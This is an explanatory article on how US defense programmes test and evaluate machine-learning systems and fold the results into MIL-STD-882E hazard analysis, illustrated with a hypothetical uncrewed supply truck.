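# Test and evaluation in risk management and safety engineering for defense AI systems

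## What testers and safety engineers do, and why machine learning changes it

Test and evaluation (T&E) means testing a system and judging, from the results and other evidence, what it can do and how it fails. System safety is the engineering discipline that identifies hazards (conditions that could lead to an accident), reduces their risk and records the risk that remains. The two disciplines depend on each other in every weapons programme of the US Department of Defense (DoD), also called the Department of War since September 2025. Safety engineers need test results to know how dangerous a system is, and testers need the list of hazards to know what to look for. Both disciplines developed for machines whose behaviour engineers could largely predict from physics and written code. Engineers can rely on these much less to predict the behaviour of systems built with machine learning, in which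 a computer derives a function from examples.

### Who does what

The programme manager is responsible for a programme's budget, schedule and results. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89 Test and Evaluation* (2020), the programme manager also funds and runs the test programme. Early on, the manager must appoint a chief developmental tester and a government test agency to lead developmental testing. The chief developmental tester chairs a working group of engineers, testers, users, intelligence specialists and certifying authorities. The group writes the test and evaluation master plan, which links tests to decisions. To prepare the plan, the programme manager draws up a table of what is already known about the system, what still has to be found out, and by when.

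Developmental testing informs engineers while they can still change the design. Both contractors and the government do it, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. In operational testing, which only the government conducts, representative users try the system in realistic conditions before full-rate production or deployment. Live-fire testing examines how lethal a system is and how well it survives attack. According to *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study for the US Air Force, the service used to keep developmental and operational testing strictly separate. Developmental testers checked flight safety and technical specifications, while operational testers checked whether a crew could accomplish the mission. An aircraft that failed operational testing went back to the developmental testers.

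Operational testers are more independent than developmental testers. On programmes under central oversight, a contractor's employees may take part in an operational test only in the jobs they would do in combat. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a senior Pentagon official, approves the test plans in writing and reports to Congress before production goes beyond its initial low rate. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.98* (2024) now governs operational testing, while the 2020 instruction still covers developmental testing. Both were on the Department of War's official list, *DoW Instructions*, in September 2026. However, GAO reports that the Secretary of Defense ordered staff cuts in the Director's office in May 2025 and called for less test oversight that November.

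Safety engineers work inside the engineering team. *System Safety*, an archived DoD page, describes their task from a programme's first day to the disposal of the last vehicle: document the hazards, assess the risk of each, reduce it, verify the reduction and have someone accept the remaining risk. The military standard MIL-STD-882E sets out the procedure. Testers contribute most directly to verification, since an engineer who adds an automatic cut-off to a robot vehicle needs evidence that the cut-off works. DoD's 2020 instruction lists "Assess system safety" among eighteen tasks for developmental testing. Before any test that may endanger people, the testers must in turn receive the relevant safety documents, including a formal acceptance of the risk of the test itself.

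The last role is that of the named official who decides whether to accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. More serious risks require a more senior official. Testers supply evidence and safety engineers rate the risk, but neither group decides whether to accept it.

### Programme risk and safety risk

"Risk management" has two meanings in a weapons programme, and people do not always say which they intend. The Department of Defense's *Risk, Issue, and Opportunity (RIO) Management Guide for Defense Acquisition Programs* (2023) covers programme risk, and defines a risk as a possible future event or condition that may harm the programme's cost, schedule and performance objectives. The programme manager and the lead systems engineer lead this work. Typical entries in their risk register are immature technology and a supplier who may deliver late.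 An event that has already happened, or is certain to happen, is an "issue", which the programme handles separately.

Safety risk concerns harm to people, property and the environment. Suppose a programme is building a cargo drone that picks its own landing spot from camera images. If the labelled training photographs arrive six months late, the programme falls behind schedule but nobody gets hurt. If the finished software mistakes a tent full of soldiers for flat ground, people may die, even though the drone met its schedule, budget and average accuracy requirements. A programme can therefore have an excellent register of schedule, cost and performance risks and still know little about its safety risk.

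The two kinds of analysis are easy to confuse because both consider how likely an event is and how bad it would be. They differ in what counts as bad and in who may accept the risk. A programme manager has wide freedom to risk a late delivery, but someone more senior must decide whether to accept a grave safety risk.

### The 2025 guidebook and its four purposes of testing

In February 2025 the developmental testing office of the US Department of Defense (DoD) issued the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). It is for government teams that plan and run developmental tests on systems with at least one AI function. Sara Jordan and David Sparrow of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that works for DoD, presented it in a webinar that June. Jordan and Sparrow explained in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation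 of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) that DoD instructions set out what programmes must do, while guidebooks help practitioners with how to do it. A programme can therefore depart from the guidebook without breaking a rule. DoD left a fuller treatment of the testers' part in risk management and safety engineering to later releases.

The guidebook groups the purposes of developmental testing under four headings:

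- Characterising performance: finding out what the system can do, where its limits lie, what defects it has and under which conditions it performs acceptably.
- Characterising risk: telling programme managers and others what could go wrong, so that they can weigh capability against danger.
- Informing systems engineering: giving designers results they can act on, from the feasibility of an idea to the quality of the training data.
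- Informing acquisition management: supporting decisions about which design to buy, when to enter the next phase and what data rights to write into a contract.

An example from the guidebook shows why the third purpose matters so much for machine learning. A detector samples the air for chemical weapons. If the contract requires only a high probability of detection, training will penalize missed attacks but not false alarms. The detector may then raise so many false alarms that troops can't use it, even though it meets its specification exactly. A tester who reads the specification early can warn the programme manager that it does not match the mission, which is far cheaper than discovering the mismatch in a field trial.

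Testers deal with risk in two senses. DoD asks them to help identify hazards and to support assessments of technology risk, some of which the law requires for acquisition programmes. Brittleness, the tendency of a model's output to change sharply after a very small change in its input, is listed as a technology risk because it may make a system too unpredictable for operational use. For a safety engineer, it is also a possible cause of an accident. One test result may therefore belong in two risk registers, with two different people responsible for acting on it.

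### AI and autonomy

The guidebook covers AI and leaves autonomy to a separate volume. Autonomy means that people have delegated a task to a machine, which then performs it without outside control. AI is one way to perform the task. An autopilot that holds altitude and heading with hand-written equations has some autonomy but uses no machine learning. A model that sorts reconnaissance photographs for an analyst uses machine learning but may have no authority to act.

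Autonomy can be a requirement, either broad, such as navigating anywhere, or narrow, such as parking without help. Using machine learning to meet that requirement is a design choice, which engineers may reverse halfway through development. Testers have to keep track of that choice, since a switch from written rules to a trained model changes the tests and instruments they need. The distinction between autonomy and machine learning blurs when a system has both, and Department of Defense documents do not draw it uniformly. The department's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information* lists a manual for operational testers on "AI-Enabled Autonomous Systems", which treats the two together.

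The guidebook also excludes AI that consists of rules written by people, such as expert systems and conventional grammar checkers. DoD regards these as ordinary software, for which standard test methods suffice. That leaves machine learning, which causes nearly all the new difficulty.

### How a model learns

A model for telling trucks from tanks in aerial photographs, for example, begins as a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers, called parameters, set to more or less random values. Developers feed in a photograph whose correct label they know, and the arithmetic turns the brightness of each pixel into a score for "truck" and a score for "tank". A training program measures how far the scores are from the right answer and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many thousands of photographs, the parameters settle at values that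 give mostly correct answers.

In symbols, if f(x, θ) is the model's output for an input x with parameters θ, and y is the correct answer, ordinary training looks for the θ that minimises the average error over n examples:

(1/n) × [error(f(x₁, θ), y₁) + … + error(f(xₙ, θ), yₙ)]

Two features of this sum matter for safety. It includes only the examples the developers collected, so it does not penalise mistakes on anything else. It is also an average, so one gross error among many thousands of good answers barely changes it. Developers hold back some examples to check the finished model, but if these come from the same collection, the check cannot reveal what that collection lacks.

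This kind of training is called supervised learning. In unsupervised learning, the model searches unlabeled data for patterns, for instance to flag unusual activity in a network. In reinforcement learning, the model makes a series of choices and is scored only at the end. The guidebook lists automated defensive weapons and electronic warfare among the uses of reinforcement learning.

### Why testers can no longer cover everything

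Even comprehensive testing covers only a sample of possible cases. Testers of a new aircraft choose a set of combinations of height, speed and weather, and infer what happens in between. They can do this because the physics of flight changes smoothly over most of its range, and they know in advance where it changes abruptly, such as near the speed of sound. Testers of two-way voice communication likewise know that it deteriorates sharply as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds. The Department of Defense's developmental testing office explains on its web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, that machine learning has no underlying theory to justify such inference. Without one, good results at two test points are weak evidence of how a system will behave between them.

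The guidebook gives five reasons for the difficulty. One is that outputs are unpredictable in practice, meaning that nobody can say beforehand which inputs will produce a wrong answer or how wrong it will be. The model need not be random, since many trained models give the same answer to exactly the same input every time. A detector may correctly identify 500 trucks in a row and then call the next one a bus, with no warning in the first 500 results. Traditional reliability figures, such as the mean time between failures, suit parts that wear out but give a commander much less information about errors like this.

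Sensitivity to small changes in input makes testing even harder. A change to a few pixels that is too faint for a person to see can switch a model's label from "truck" to "bus". Testers usually repeat a failure to study it, but a second flight over the same truck, in almost the same light, gives the model slightly different numbers, and the error may not come back.

Many machine learning models are also opaque. Testers can read conventional software and reason about cases they have not run, but with these models they can do so only to a very limited extent, or not at all. No line of code in the truck detector describes a truck, so an engineer who inspects it cannot easily tell whether the model has learned to recognise the vehicle or the road beneath it.

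The fourth reason is the number of parameters. A vision model may have hundreds of millions and a language model billions, and a single parameter seldom has a meaning that a person could check. DoD also uses "parameter space" for the range of conditions in which a system has to work, and the number of combinations there is a problem too. Ten conditions, such as light, range, weather and camouflage, with five settings each make 9,765,625 combinations, not counting changes to individual pixels.

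Finally, a model depends on its training data in complicated ways. The National Academies committee considered it certain that models in service will encounter conditions their training data did not represent, and gave the example of a model that mislabels an object because its training data included nothing of that kind. In a system that informs the choice of targets, such an error may kill the wrong people. Faults in the data are no easier to deal with because the effect of corrupted data is hard to trace in the finished model, as Jordan and Sparrow point out.

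These reasons overlap, since sensitivity is one cause of unpredictability and opacity is due in good part to the number of parameters. Not all of them are unique to machine learning, because large conventional programs also have more states than anyone can test. DoD accordingly limits its claim to "many AI components", and its developmental testing office sometimes uses the milder word "challenging" on its web page. The main argument for treating machine learning differently is that testers lose smooth behaviour between test points and also lose the readable code that might have made up for that loss.

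Developers retrain models often, so the version in the vehicle may not be the one testers examined last month. The Air Force's old sequence of developmental testing followed by operational testing was meant for designs that did not change. The National Academies committee concluded that this process had worked for some seventy years but fails when applied to AI.

DoD's response is to separate testing from evaluation. Testing measures a model's performance, but it can cover only a small part of the conditions the model may meet. Evaluators still have to judge how it will perform in the rest, so they must also draw on other evidence, such as how the developers gathered their data, what happens in simulations, and how the system performs after fielding. For safety engineers, machine learning makes it harder to estimate likelihood, one of the two factors in every risk rating. Testers could once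 give them a failure rate for a component that held across its normal conditions of use. A trained model's failure rate may hold only in conditions very similar to those of the test.

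## Finding hazards and rating their risk

Before testers can estimate how often a system will cause an accident, safety engineers have to work out which accidents are possible. They follow the procedure in MIL-STD-882E, the 2012 *System Safety* standard. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists a September 2023 amendment as the current version. A presentation to the NDIA, an association of defence companies, links the amendment to DoD's work on reducing civilian harm. According to AcqNotes, a reference site for acquisition staff, programmes must assess hazards from AI and autonomy through the same process as other hazards.

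In a hypothetical example, an army wants an uncrewed truck to carry water and ammunition to forward units. The truck weighs ten tonnes when loaded and follows stored waypoints along gravel roads at up to 40 km/h. It shares those roads with soldiers and civilians and must stop for them. A camera feeds a detector, a trained model that marks people in each image. Hand-written software applies the brakes when a marked person is in the truck's path. A supervisor in a command post watches video from four trucks and can stop any of them by radio.

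In the standard, a causal factor triggers a hazard, which may end in a mishap, the military term for an accident. Low sun shining into the truck's camera is a causal factor, driving towards a person without braking is the hazard, and hitting the person is the mishap. A mishap is unintentional by definition, so harm to a weapon's intended target does not count as one.

### The eight steps

The standard sets out eight steps, which engineers may have to repeat as the design changes:

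1. Document the approach. The programme manager and the contractor write down how they will manage hazards and set up a hazard tracking system, a database open to both.
2. Identify hazards. Engineers examine the hardware, the software, the points where people interact with them, the intended use and the surroundings. They also study accidents involving similar systems.
3. Assess the risk. Each hazard receives a severity category and a probability level.
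4. Identify possible safeguards and estimate how far each would reduce the risk.
5. Reduce the risk by choosing safeguards and building them in.
6. Verify that the safeguards are in place, and validate that they work.
7. Accept the remaining risk. The proper authority must do this before anyone exposes people, equipment or the environment to the hazard.
8. Manage the risk for the rest of the system's life, watching for changes in users, missions, hardware and software.

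The tracking system holds up to three kinds of risk rating for each hazard. The initial risk is the first assessment and stays on file as a baseline. The target risk is the level that the programme manager plans to reach with safeguards. An event risk applies to one version of the system during one event, such as a field test. The truck might have a high initial risk and still be safe enough for a trial on an empty range with a driver in the cab. One system may therefore need several risk acceptances before it enters service.

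### Severity, probability and the matrix

A hazard's severity depends on its worst consequence, whether injury, environmental damage or financial loss. The categories for injury and financial loss are as follows.

| Category | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical (2) | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to under $10 million |
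| Marginal (3) | Injury or illness costing at least one working day | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible (4) | Injury or illness costing no working day | Under $100,000 |

One death, fifty deaths and the loss of an empty $10 million aircraft all fall into the same category. If those differences matter to a programme, it has to record them separately.

Probability levels run from A to F, and their binding definitions are in words. "Occasional", for example, means likely to occur sometime in the life of an item. An appendix gives example figures, but only as guidance. Severity and probability together give a code such as 1C, which a matrix maps to one of four risk levels.

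| Probability | Example figure | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A) | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (B) | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (C) | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (D) | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
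| Improbable (E) | Under 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Eliminated (F) | Cannot occur | – | – | – | – |

A hazard that could kill someone rates as Medium or above until engineers remove it altogether. Training, warnings and protective equipment cannot move it to Eliminated. The Remote probability level covers a thousandfold range, much wider than the levels next to it. An accident with a chance of 1 in 2,000 therefore has the same code as one with a chance of 1 in 900,000, although testers would need far more evidence to support the smaller figure.

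The figures mean little without a unit of exposure, such as a kilometre, a flight hour, a missile firing or the whole life of one item. Suppose a truck of this type hits a person once in every two million kilometres. The probability per kilometre is 0.0000005, which is Improbable and gives a Medium risk. If each truck covers 200,000 kilometres before the army retires it, the expected number of accidents per truck is 0.1. The probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5 per cent, which is Probable and gives a High risk. A fleet of 500 trucks would hit about 50 people over their lifetimes. Because the same truck can receive different ratings depending on the unit, programmes must document the numerical definitions they use.

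Under the standard, appropriate and representative frequency data are generally preferable to qualitative judgement when available. Such data are hard to obtain for a trained model.

### Choosing safeguards

The standard ranks safeguards from most to least effective, and engineers move down the ranking only when the better options are not feasible or not sufficient. For the truck, the ranking might look like this:

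- Remove the hazard by choosing a different design, such as a fenced track that people cannot enter.
- Alter the design to make the accident rarer or milder, for instance by limiting the truck to 20 km/h.
- Add an engineered feature that interrupts the accident, such as a radar that applies the brakes without any input from the camera.
- Add a warning device, such as a siren.
- Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment, such as a briefing that tells soldiers to keep off the road.

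For Catastrophic and Critical hazards, programmes should avoid relying on signs, procedures and training alone. Retraining the detector on more photographs would be a design change, so it ranks fairly high. But the ranking is only a general guide to effectiveness, so someone still has to show that the new model misses fewer people.

### Where testers come in

Testing is one of four ways to check a safeguard, along with analysis, demonstration and inspection. The detailed duties are in a set of tasks at the back of the standard, and a contractor has to perform only the tasks named in the contract. If a contract cites the standard but names no tasks, only the definitions and general requirements are binding, so testers have good reason to read the draft contract.

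Task 303 covers the contractor's participation in testing. Before a test, the contractor helps determine which safeguards the test will check and by what criteria, and which known hazards will be present. Afterwards, it analyses the results to judge whether the safeguards worked, look for new hazards and revise the ratings of known ones. This analysis includes incidents during the test, so the safety engineers should hear about it if the truck brakes for a road sign during a fuel consumption trial.

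Task 401 covers safety verification. If analysis or inspection cannot show whether a safeguard is adequate, the contractor must specify and carry out tests. The contractor must also consider causing failures on purpose or simulating them. On the truck, testers could smear mud on the lens or cut the radio link. When a safety test is not feasible, the contractor recommends a substitute, such as engineering analysis, a laboratory test, a mock-up or a simulation. Testers cannot send real people in front of a ten-tonne truck to check its braking, so much of the evidence for this vehicle will have to come from dummies and simulation.

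Testers depend heavily on Task 208, functional hazard analysis, because it produces much of the list they work from. Engineers break the system down into functions and consider what would happen if each one stopped, worked poorly, did the wrong thing, or acted at the wrong time or in the wrong order. The truck could stop detecting people entirely when the camera loses power. It could also miss people who are lying down, report people who are not there, or detect a pedestrian too late to stop. For each failure, the engineers trace the consequences to the accident and rate the risk. They then assign the function to hardware, software or a human operator and write requirements to remove or reduce the hazard. They do this as early as possible, since a requirement for a second sensor costs little before the design is fixed.

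### The separate route for software

Engineers follow the same steps for software, but they do not estimate its probability of failure. The standard explains that they usually write software for one application, so there is no history from which to calculate a failure rate, and that they cannot estimate its reliability as they would for hardware. Identical pumps fail at different times, and engineers can count the failures, but every copy of a program contains the same mistakes and fails when it receives an input that triggers one.

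Engineers therefore combine severity with the degree of control that the software has over dangerous hardware. There are five control categories:

- Autonomous (1): the software controls the hardware, and nothing else can reliably detect a fault and step in before the accident.
- Semi-autonomous (2): the software controls the hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene. Software that displays a warning on which an operator must act at once also belongs here.
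- Redundant fault tolerant (3): the software issues commands that something or someone else must complete, and there are redundant, independent protections for every defined hazardous condition. Software that supplies safety-critical information for decisions can also qualify if it has such protections.
- Influential (4): the software provides safety-related information, but the operator does not have to act on it to avoid an accident.
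- No safety impact (5).

A second matrix turns the control category and severity into a software criticality index.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous (1) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous (2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault tolerant (3) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential (4) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact (5) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

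The index sets the level of rigor, which is the minimum amount of analysis and testing. At index 1, the programme must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. At index 2 it may leave out the code analysis, and at index 3 the design analysis as well. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no further safety analysis or testing.

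This second matrix looks like the risk matrix, but an index of 1 means that the programme must examine the software very thoroughly before anyone can judge its contribution to the risk, not that the software is dangerous. If the programme skips this work, it must record the contribution as High. The programme manager then either pays for the missing work or prepares a formal request for someone to accept a High risk. If the programme skips the work required for a lower level, it must record the contribution as Serious for index 2, Medium for index 3 and Low for index 4.

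Once the work is complete, engineers can rate any defect they have found using a method suggested in an appendix. For Catastrophic and Critical accidents, the rating depends largely on how many independent barriers would remain if the defect occurred. The risk is High if no barriers remain, Serious if one remains, Medium if two remain and Low if three remain. Engineers can use this method without knowing how often the defect will occur.

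### What the software route leaves open for a learned model

A trained detector fits this scheme badly because the software route has no step that uses a measured error rate and no rule for deciding how far to trust one. Developers routinely measure such rates, and may find, for example, that the model misses one person in every 500 test photographs. That figure applies only to people photographed in similar conditions, although it resembles the failure probability that engineers lack for ordinary software.

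The required analysis is the bigger problem. The standard relies on careful work to give confidence that software will perform as specified, and at index 1 that work includes reading the code. For conventional code at this level, testers can check that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the rule is "brake when a person is in the path and the truck is moving", three cases are enough: both conditions true, then each of them false in turn. A detector has no such rules to check, so an engineer could approve every line of its code and still know almost nothing about which people the truck will stop for.

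Programmes may use other matrices if their military service formally approves them. However, the software appendix advises that any alternative should require at least as much work as the standard matrix. It does not explain what counts as equivalent work when there is no meaningful code to read.

In 2021, engineers at two US Navy weapons centres studied safety analysis of machine-learning functions for the Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity, which oversees weapons safety in the Navy. No guidance on such analysis existed at the time, according to *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021). The team devised a hypothetical system in which two robots ride partway on pickup trucks, walk the rest and hand hazardous packages to one particular person at the same moment. Each robot navigates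 by satellite until it is near the recipient, when an image-recognition model trained largely on synthetic pictures takes over. Giving a package to the wrong person counts as a Catastrophic mishap. The two-stage navigation resembles that of a guided weapon, and the team based its designs on research under way at naval commands.

Nagy and Sivapragasam found no gap in how functional hazard analysis identifies the functions that matter for safety. Whether the recognition software is learned or hand-written, a wrong delivery is equally severe and the software has the same degree of control. They found a gap later, when the index required code analysis that nobody could perform on a learned function. They mainly advised giving machine learning less control. For a Catastrophic hazard, software that controls the hardware can at best be categorized as redundant fault tolerant, which gives index 2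 and removes the need for code analysis.

The team also proposed a test for deciding which functions need special treatment. A function scores one point if developers build it from approximations such as simulated data, and another if they build it from a sample of the cases it will handle. A score of one or two makes it an "AI Type". Developers who already have every possible input and its correct output can write ordinary code instead of using machine learning.

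Three of the team's six recommendations concern functional hazard analysis. Engineers should score each safety-significant function, verify that it needs machine learning, and justify any autonomy by explaining why a human or conventional technology cannot check the output. The other three concern more detailed subsystem analysis. They include questions about whether corrupted data could reach the model and whether the training data match what the model will receive in service. The team tried the questions on a small classifier with 17 input attributes and five output classes.

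These were sensible questions, but the study could not show that answering them prevents accidents, because its invented system was still under construction. The answers are explanations, with no threshold for passing or failing. Moving a learned function to index 2 also solves only part of the problem, because the programme must still analyse the function's design, and a neural network's design reveals little more about its mistakes than its code does. *Functional Hazard Analysis (FHA) and Subsystem Hazard Analysis (SSHA)* (Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards, 2021), the slides for the same talk, compares an AI system with a trained person, who is expected to succeed most of the time, but this is a judgement about probability, which the standard's software route was designed to avoid.

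In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kroll and Berzins (2022) of the Naval Postgraduate School traced the trouble to the specification. They explain that engineers verify software by comparing its behaviour with a description of what it should do. For a learned model, that description exists only implicitly, in the choice of data and training objective. Nobody has written down what a person looks like in terms of pixels, so engineers can only check a person detector against more labelled pictures.

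Kroll and Berzins discuss a partial remedy, which is to put limits around the model and show that anything it does within them is safe. The truck's engineers could write conventional code that keeps the truck below 20 km/h near villages, regardless of the detector's output. The guarantee would depend on an accurate map of where people live, and the map could become outdated as war displaces them. Kroll and Berzins warn that such assumptions are hard to validate and may stop being true.

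They also advise assessors to expect worse results in service than in the laboratory, because a finite dataset cannot cover every situation in an open world. They call this drop necessary, which is a little too strong, since a system could perform better in an easy deployment than in a hard test. Expecting a drop is still the prudent default. Assessors should estimate how large it may be, whether an enemy could cause it, and how long the data will remain valid.

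The two naval studies treat human supervision differently. Nagy and Sivapragasam treat a human in the loop as one way to reduce the software's control. Kroll and Berzins point to research showing that supervisors of automated systems often fail to catch errors. Supervisors misread what mode the machine is in, come to depend on it, tire of alarms and lose skills they no longer practise. Kroll and Berzins think programmes can manage these problems with help from human-factors experts. But a programme that moves its software into a safer category because a human supervises it is assuming that the supervisor is effective, and it should have evidence for that.

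### Hazards that self-driving cars have revealed

Functional hazard analysis depends on people imagining how a function could go wrong, and self-driving cars have failed in ways that engineers did not imagine. In *Identifying AI Hazards and Responsibility Gaps* (2025), Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, connects the search for such hazards with the problem of who is responsible for them. In her slides *Deploying AI*, she draws five lessons from driverless cars: automation replaces drivers' mistakes with programmers' mistakes; AI can fail in surprising ways; estimates of probability cannot replace judgement under uncertainty; maintaining an AI system matters as much as building it; and whoever introduces one should understand its effects on the wider system.

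One of the surprises is phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no obvious reason and the vehicle behind may run into it. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* reports that experts at first blamed human drivers for following too closely. By May 2022, however, the US road safety regulator had received 758 complaints about phantom braking in two Tesla models. Stopping can therefore be a hazard for the supply truck too, especially in a convoy. This hazard is linked to the hazard of missing a person, because making the detector more sensitive so that it misses fewer people usually causes more false alarms.

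Two accidents involving driverless Cruise cars in San Francisco show other gaps that a hazard list might have. In one, a car crashed while turning left in front of an oncoming Toyota Prius, and several people were injured, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 293*. A list that covered only pedestrian detection would leave out accidents of this kind.

The other accident happened in October 2023, after a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian. The Cruise car braked hard but could not avoid hitting her as well. It did not detect that she was underneath, and it carried out a manoeuvre meant to bring it to a safe stop, which dragged her along the road and made her injuries worse.

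Analysts who examine only the detector may overlook this kind of hazard. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) makes that criticism of current practice, which tends to look at training data or models in isolation. The paper adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which treats safety as a property of the whole system. Analysts using this method consider how each command, such as "brake", could cause harm if it were missing, unnecessary, badly timed or ended too soon. For the supply truck, considering a "brake" command that ends too soon would lead an analyst to examine what happens when the truck releases its brakes after hitting someone.

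### The supply truck's hazard entry

To classify the truck's software, engineers have to know whether anything else could prevent the accident in time. At 40 km/h, the truck travels 11.1 metres per second. If the automatic system takes half a second to react and the loaded truck slows by 4 metres per second every second on gravel, the truck covers 5.6 metres before the brakes act and 15.4 metres while braking, about 21 metres in all. If the video delay and the supervisor's reaction time total two seconds, stopping the truck by radio takes about 38 metres. The supervisor cannot stop the truck before it reaches someone who steps onto the road 25 metres ahead, so the original design belongs in the autonomous category.

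| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The truck drives towards a person in its path and does not brake in time |
| Causal factors | The detector misses the person or reports too late; the camera is dirty or dazzled; the brakes are faulty |
| Mishap | The truck hits the person |
| Severity | Catastrophic (1) |
| Unit of exposure | The life of one truck, 200,000 km |
| Initial risk | Occasional, code 1C: High |
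| Software control category | Autonomous (1) |
| Software criticality index | 1 |
| Proposed safeguards | A 20 km/h limit near villages; a radar with its own hand-written braking rule |
| Target risk | Remote, code 1D: Serious |

The initial probability is a judgement expressed in words because no test data exist yet. By the example figures, the target is a chance of less than 1 in 1,000 that a given truck will ever hit someone, or fewer than one such accident in roughly 200 million kilometres. To reach Medium, the programme would need an accident rate a thousand times lower than this target.

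Adding the radar would probably move the detector into the semi-autonomous category, since an independent mechanism could now intervene. But the index for a Catastrophic hazard would still be 1, so the programme would still have to do a code analysis, which means little for a learned model. If it didn't, it would have to record the software's contribution as High, even if the trucks performed well enough in trials to support a rating of Serious. The programme manager would need either an approved substitute for that analysis or someone willing to accept a High risk.

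False stops and movement after a collision need entries of their own. Together, the three entries give the testers their questions:

- In which conditions does the detector miss people, and how often in each? Posture, clothing, darkness and dust are obvious candidates.
- How far away is a person when the detector first reports them, and does it keep reporting them until the truck has stopped?
- Does the radar tend to miss the same people as the camera, such as someone lying on the road?
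- How often does the truck brake for nothing, and can the vehicle behind it stop in time?
- How quickly does a supervisor notice danger on one of four screens after several uneventful hours?
- After a collision, does the truck stay still until someone has checked underneath it?
- Which of these results still hold after developers retrain the detector?

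## Planning tests from the hazard list

The supply truck's hazard entries gave its testers seven questions to answer. For each one, testers have to choose what to measure and at which level: the data, the model on its own, the complete system, or the system with its users. They also have to decide whether a simulation or an analysis is enough or they need a live test.

### From a hazard to a measurement

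The most serious hazard is that the truck does not brake in time for a person. Testers can't judge this hazard from the accuracy that developers usually report, which is the share of pictures the detector labels correctly. At 40 km/h the truck needs about 21 metres to stop, so testers need to know how often the detector has reported a person by the time that person is 21 metres away. At 20 km/h the truck stops in under 7 metres, and a detector that reports too late at 40 km/h may be good enough. Testers therefore can't set a pass mark until the engineers have settled the speed limit.

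Testers should also count misses per encounter with a person rather than per picture. A camera that takes ten pictures a second photographs the same person about 35 times while the truck closes from 60 metres to 21. If the detector misses people in one picture out of ten, it might miss each person now and then, which is harmless, or it might detect nine people out of ten every time and never detect the tenth. The miss rate per picture is the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

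Requirements that compare a system with humans are hard to test. The Department of Defense's guidebook warns against comparisons such as "detects targets as well as humans". If the truck must stop "as reliably as a human driver", the requirement doesn't specify whether that means an average driver or the best one, or typical or worst performance. Setting a maximum miss rate at a stated distance and in stated conditions avoids this ambiguity.

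For the truck, the plan might begin like this:

| Question | Measure | Level | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the detector have learned to recognise everyone it will meet? | Number of labelled people by posture, clothing, light and dust | Data | Analysis of the training set |
| Whom does it miss? | Share of people it has not reported by 21 metres, in each condition | Model | Recorded footage, then simulation |
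| Do the camera and the radar miss the same people? | Share of dummies that both miss | System | Live test with dummies |
| How dangerous are false stops? | False stops per 1,000 km, and the gap that a following vehicle needs | System | Long drives on closed roads, plus a braking calculation |
| Does the truck stay still after hitting someone? | Any movement before a person has checked underneath | System | Live test with a dummy, plus a review of the hand-written code |
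| Does the supervisor notice danger in time? | Seconds from danger appearing on a screen to the stop command | System with users | Simulator trial with soldiers, several hours into a shift |

The data analysis costs little and can start before the truck is built. If nobody in the training pictures is lying down, the testers can tell the developers straight away and plan extra trials with dummies on the ground. A good result at one level does not guarantee a good result at the next. For example, a detector that works well on recorded footage may still report people too late when it runs on the truck's computer.

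The DoD guidebook has a longer list of questions for testers, divided into four steps that cover the data, the model, the system and its performance after fielding. Two of the questions connect the tests directly to safety engineering. While assessing the model, the team should check whether anyone has identified its potentially hazardous states, so that testers can examine them later in the whole system. Before testing the system, the team should check whether anyone has identified the data that the safety documents will need.

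### What simulation and analysis can answer

Simulation avoids putting people at risk and lets the truck's testers try every kind of weather without waiting for it. The most faithful simulation runs the truck's actual software in real time and feeds it artificial sensor data. DoD warns that tests may miss important failures unless they run the real software on the intended processors.

The artificial images are a harder problem because a trained model may react to detail that people ignore. An image that looks perfect to an engineer may lack the detail that makes the detector fail, such as the way dust scatters low sunlight. DoD policy requires verification, validation and accreditation (VV&A) of simulations, which means checking that a simulation is correct and suits its purpose, and officially approving it for a stated use. Testers will probably have to repeat VV&A for simulations that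 DoD has already accredited for conventional systems. The policy also covers machine-learning models and their data, but the military services had published no VV&A procedures for the models by the time the guidebook appeared.

Testers can compare a simulation with live trials only where they have live data. DoD acknowledges that existing methods cannot validate a simulation where live data are absent and the system's behaviour may change abruptly. Its AI office considers current simulations not yet ready for mission-realistic testing of AI.

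Simulation is still useful for finding failures. Testers could simulate thousands of approaches to a pedestrian, pick out those in which the detector fails or nearly fails, and recreate them on gravel with dummies. The guidebook quotes similar advice from the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon. A failure in both simulation and the physical test is convincing evidence of a defect, whereas a simulation run without failures is much weaker evidence of safety.

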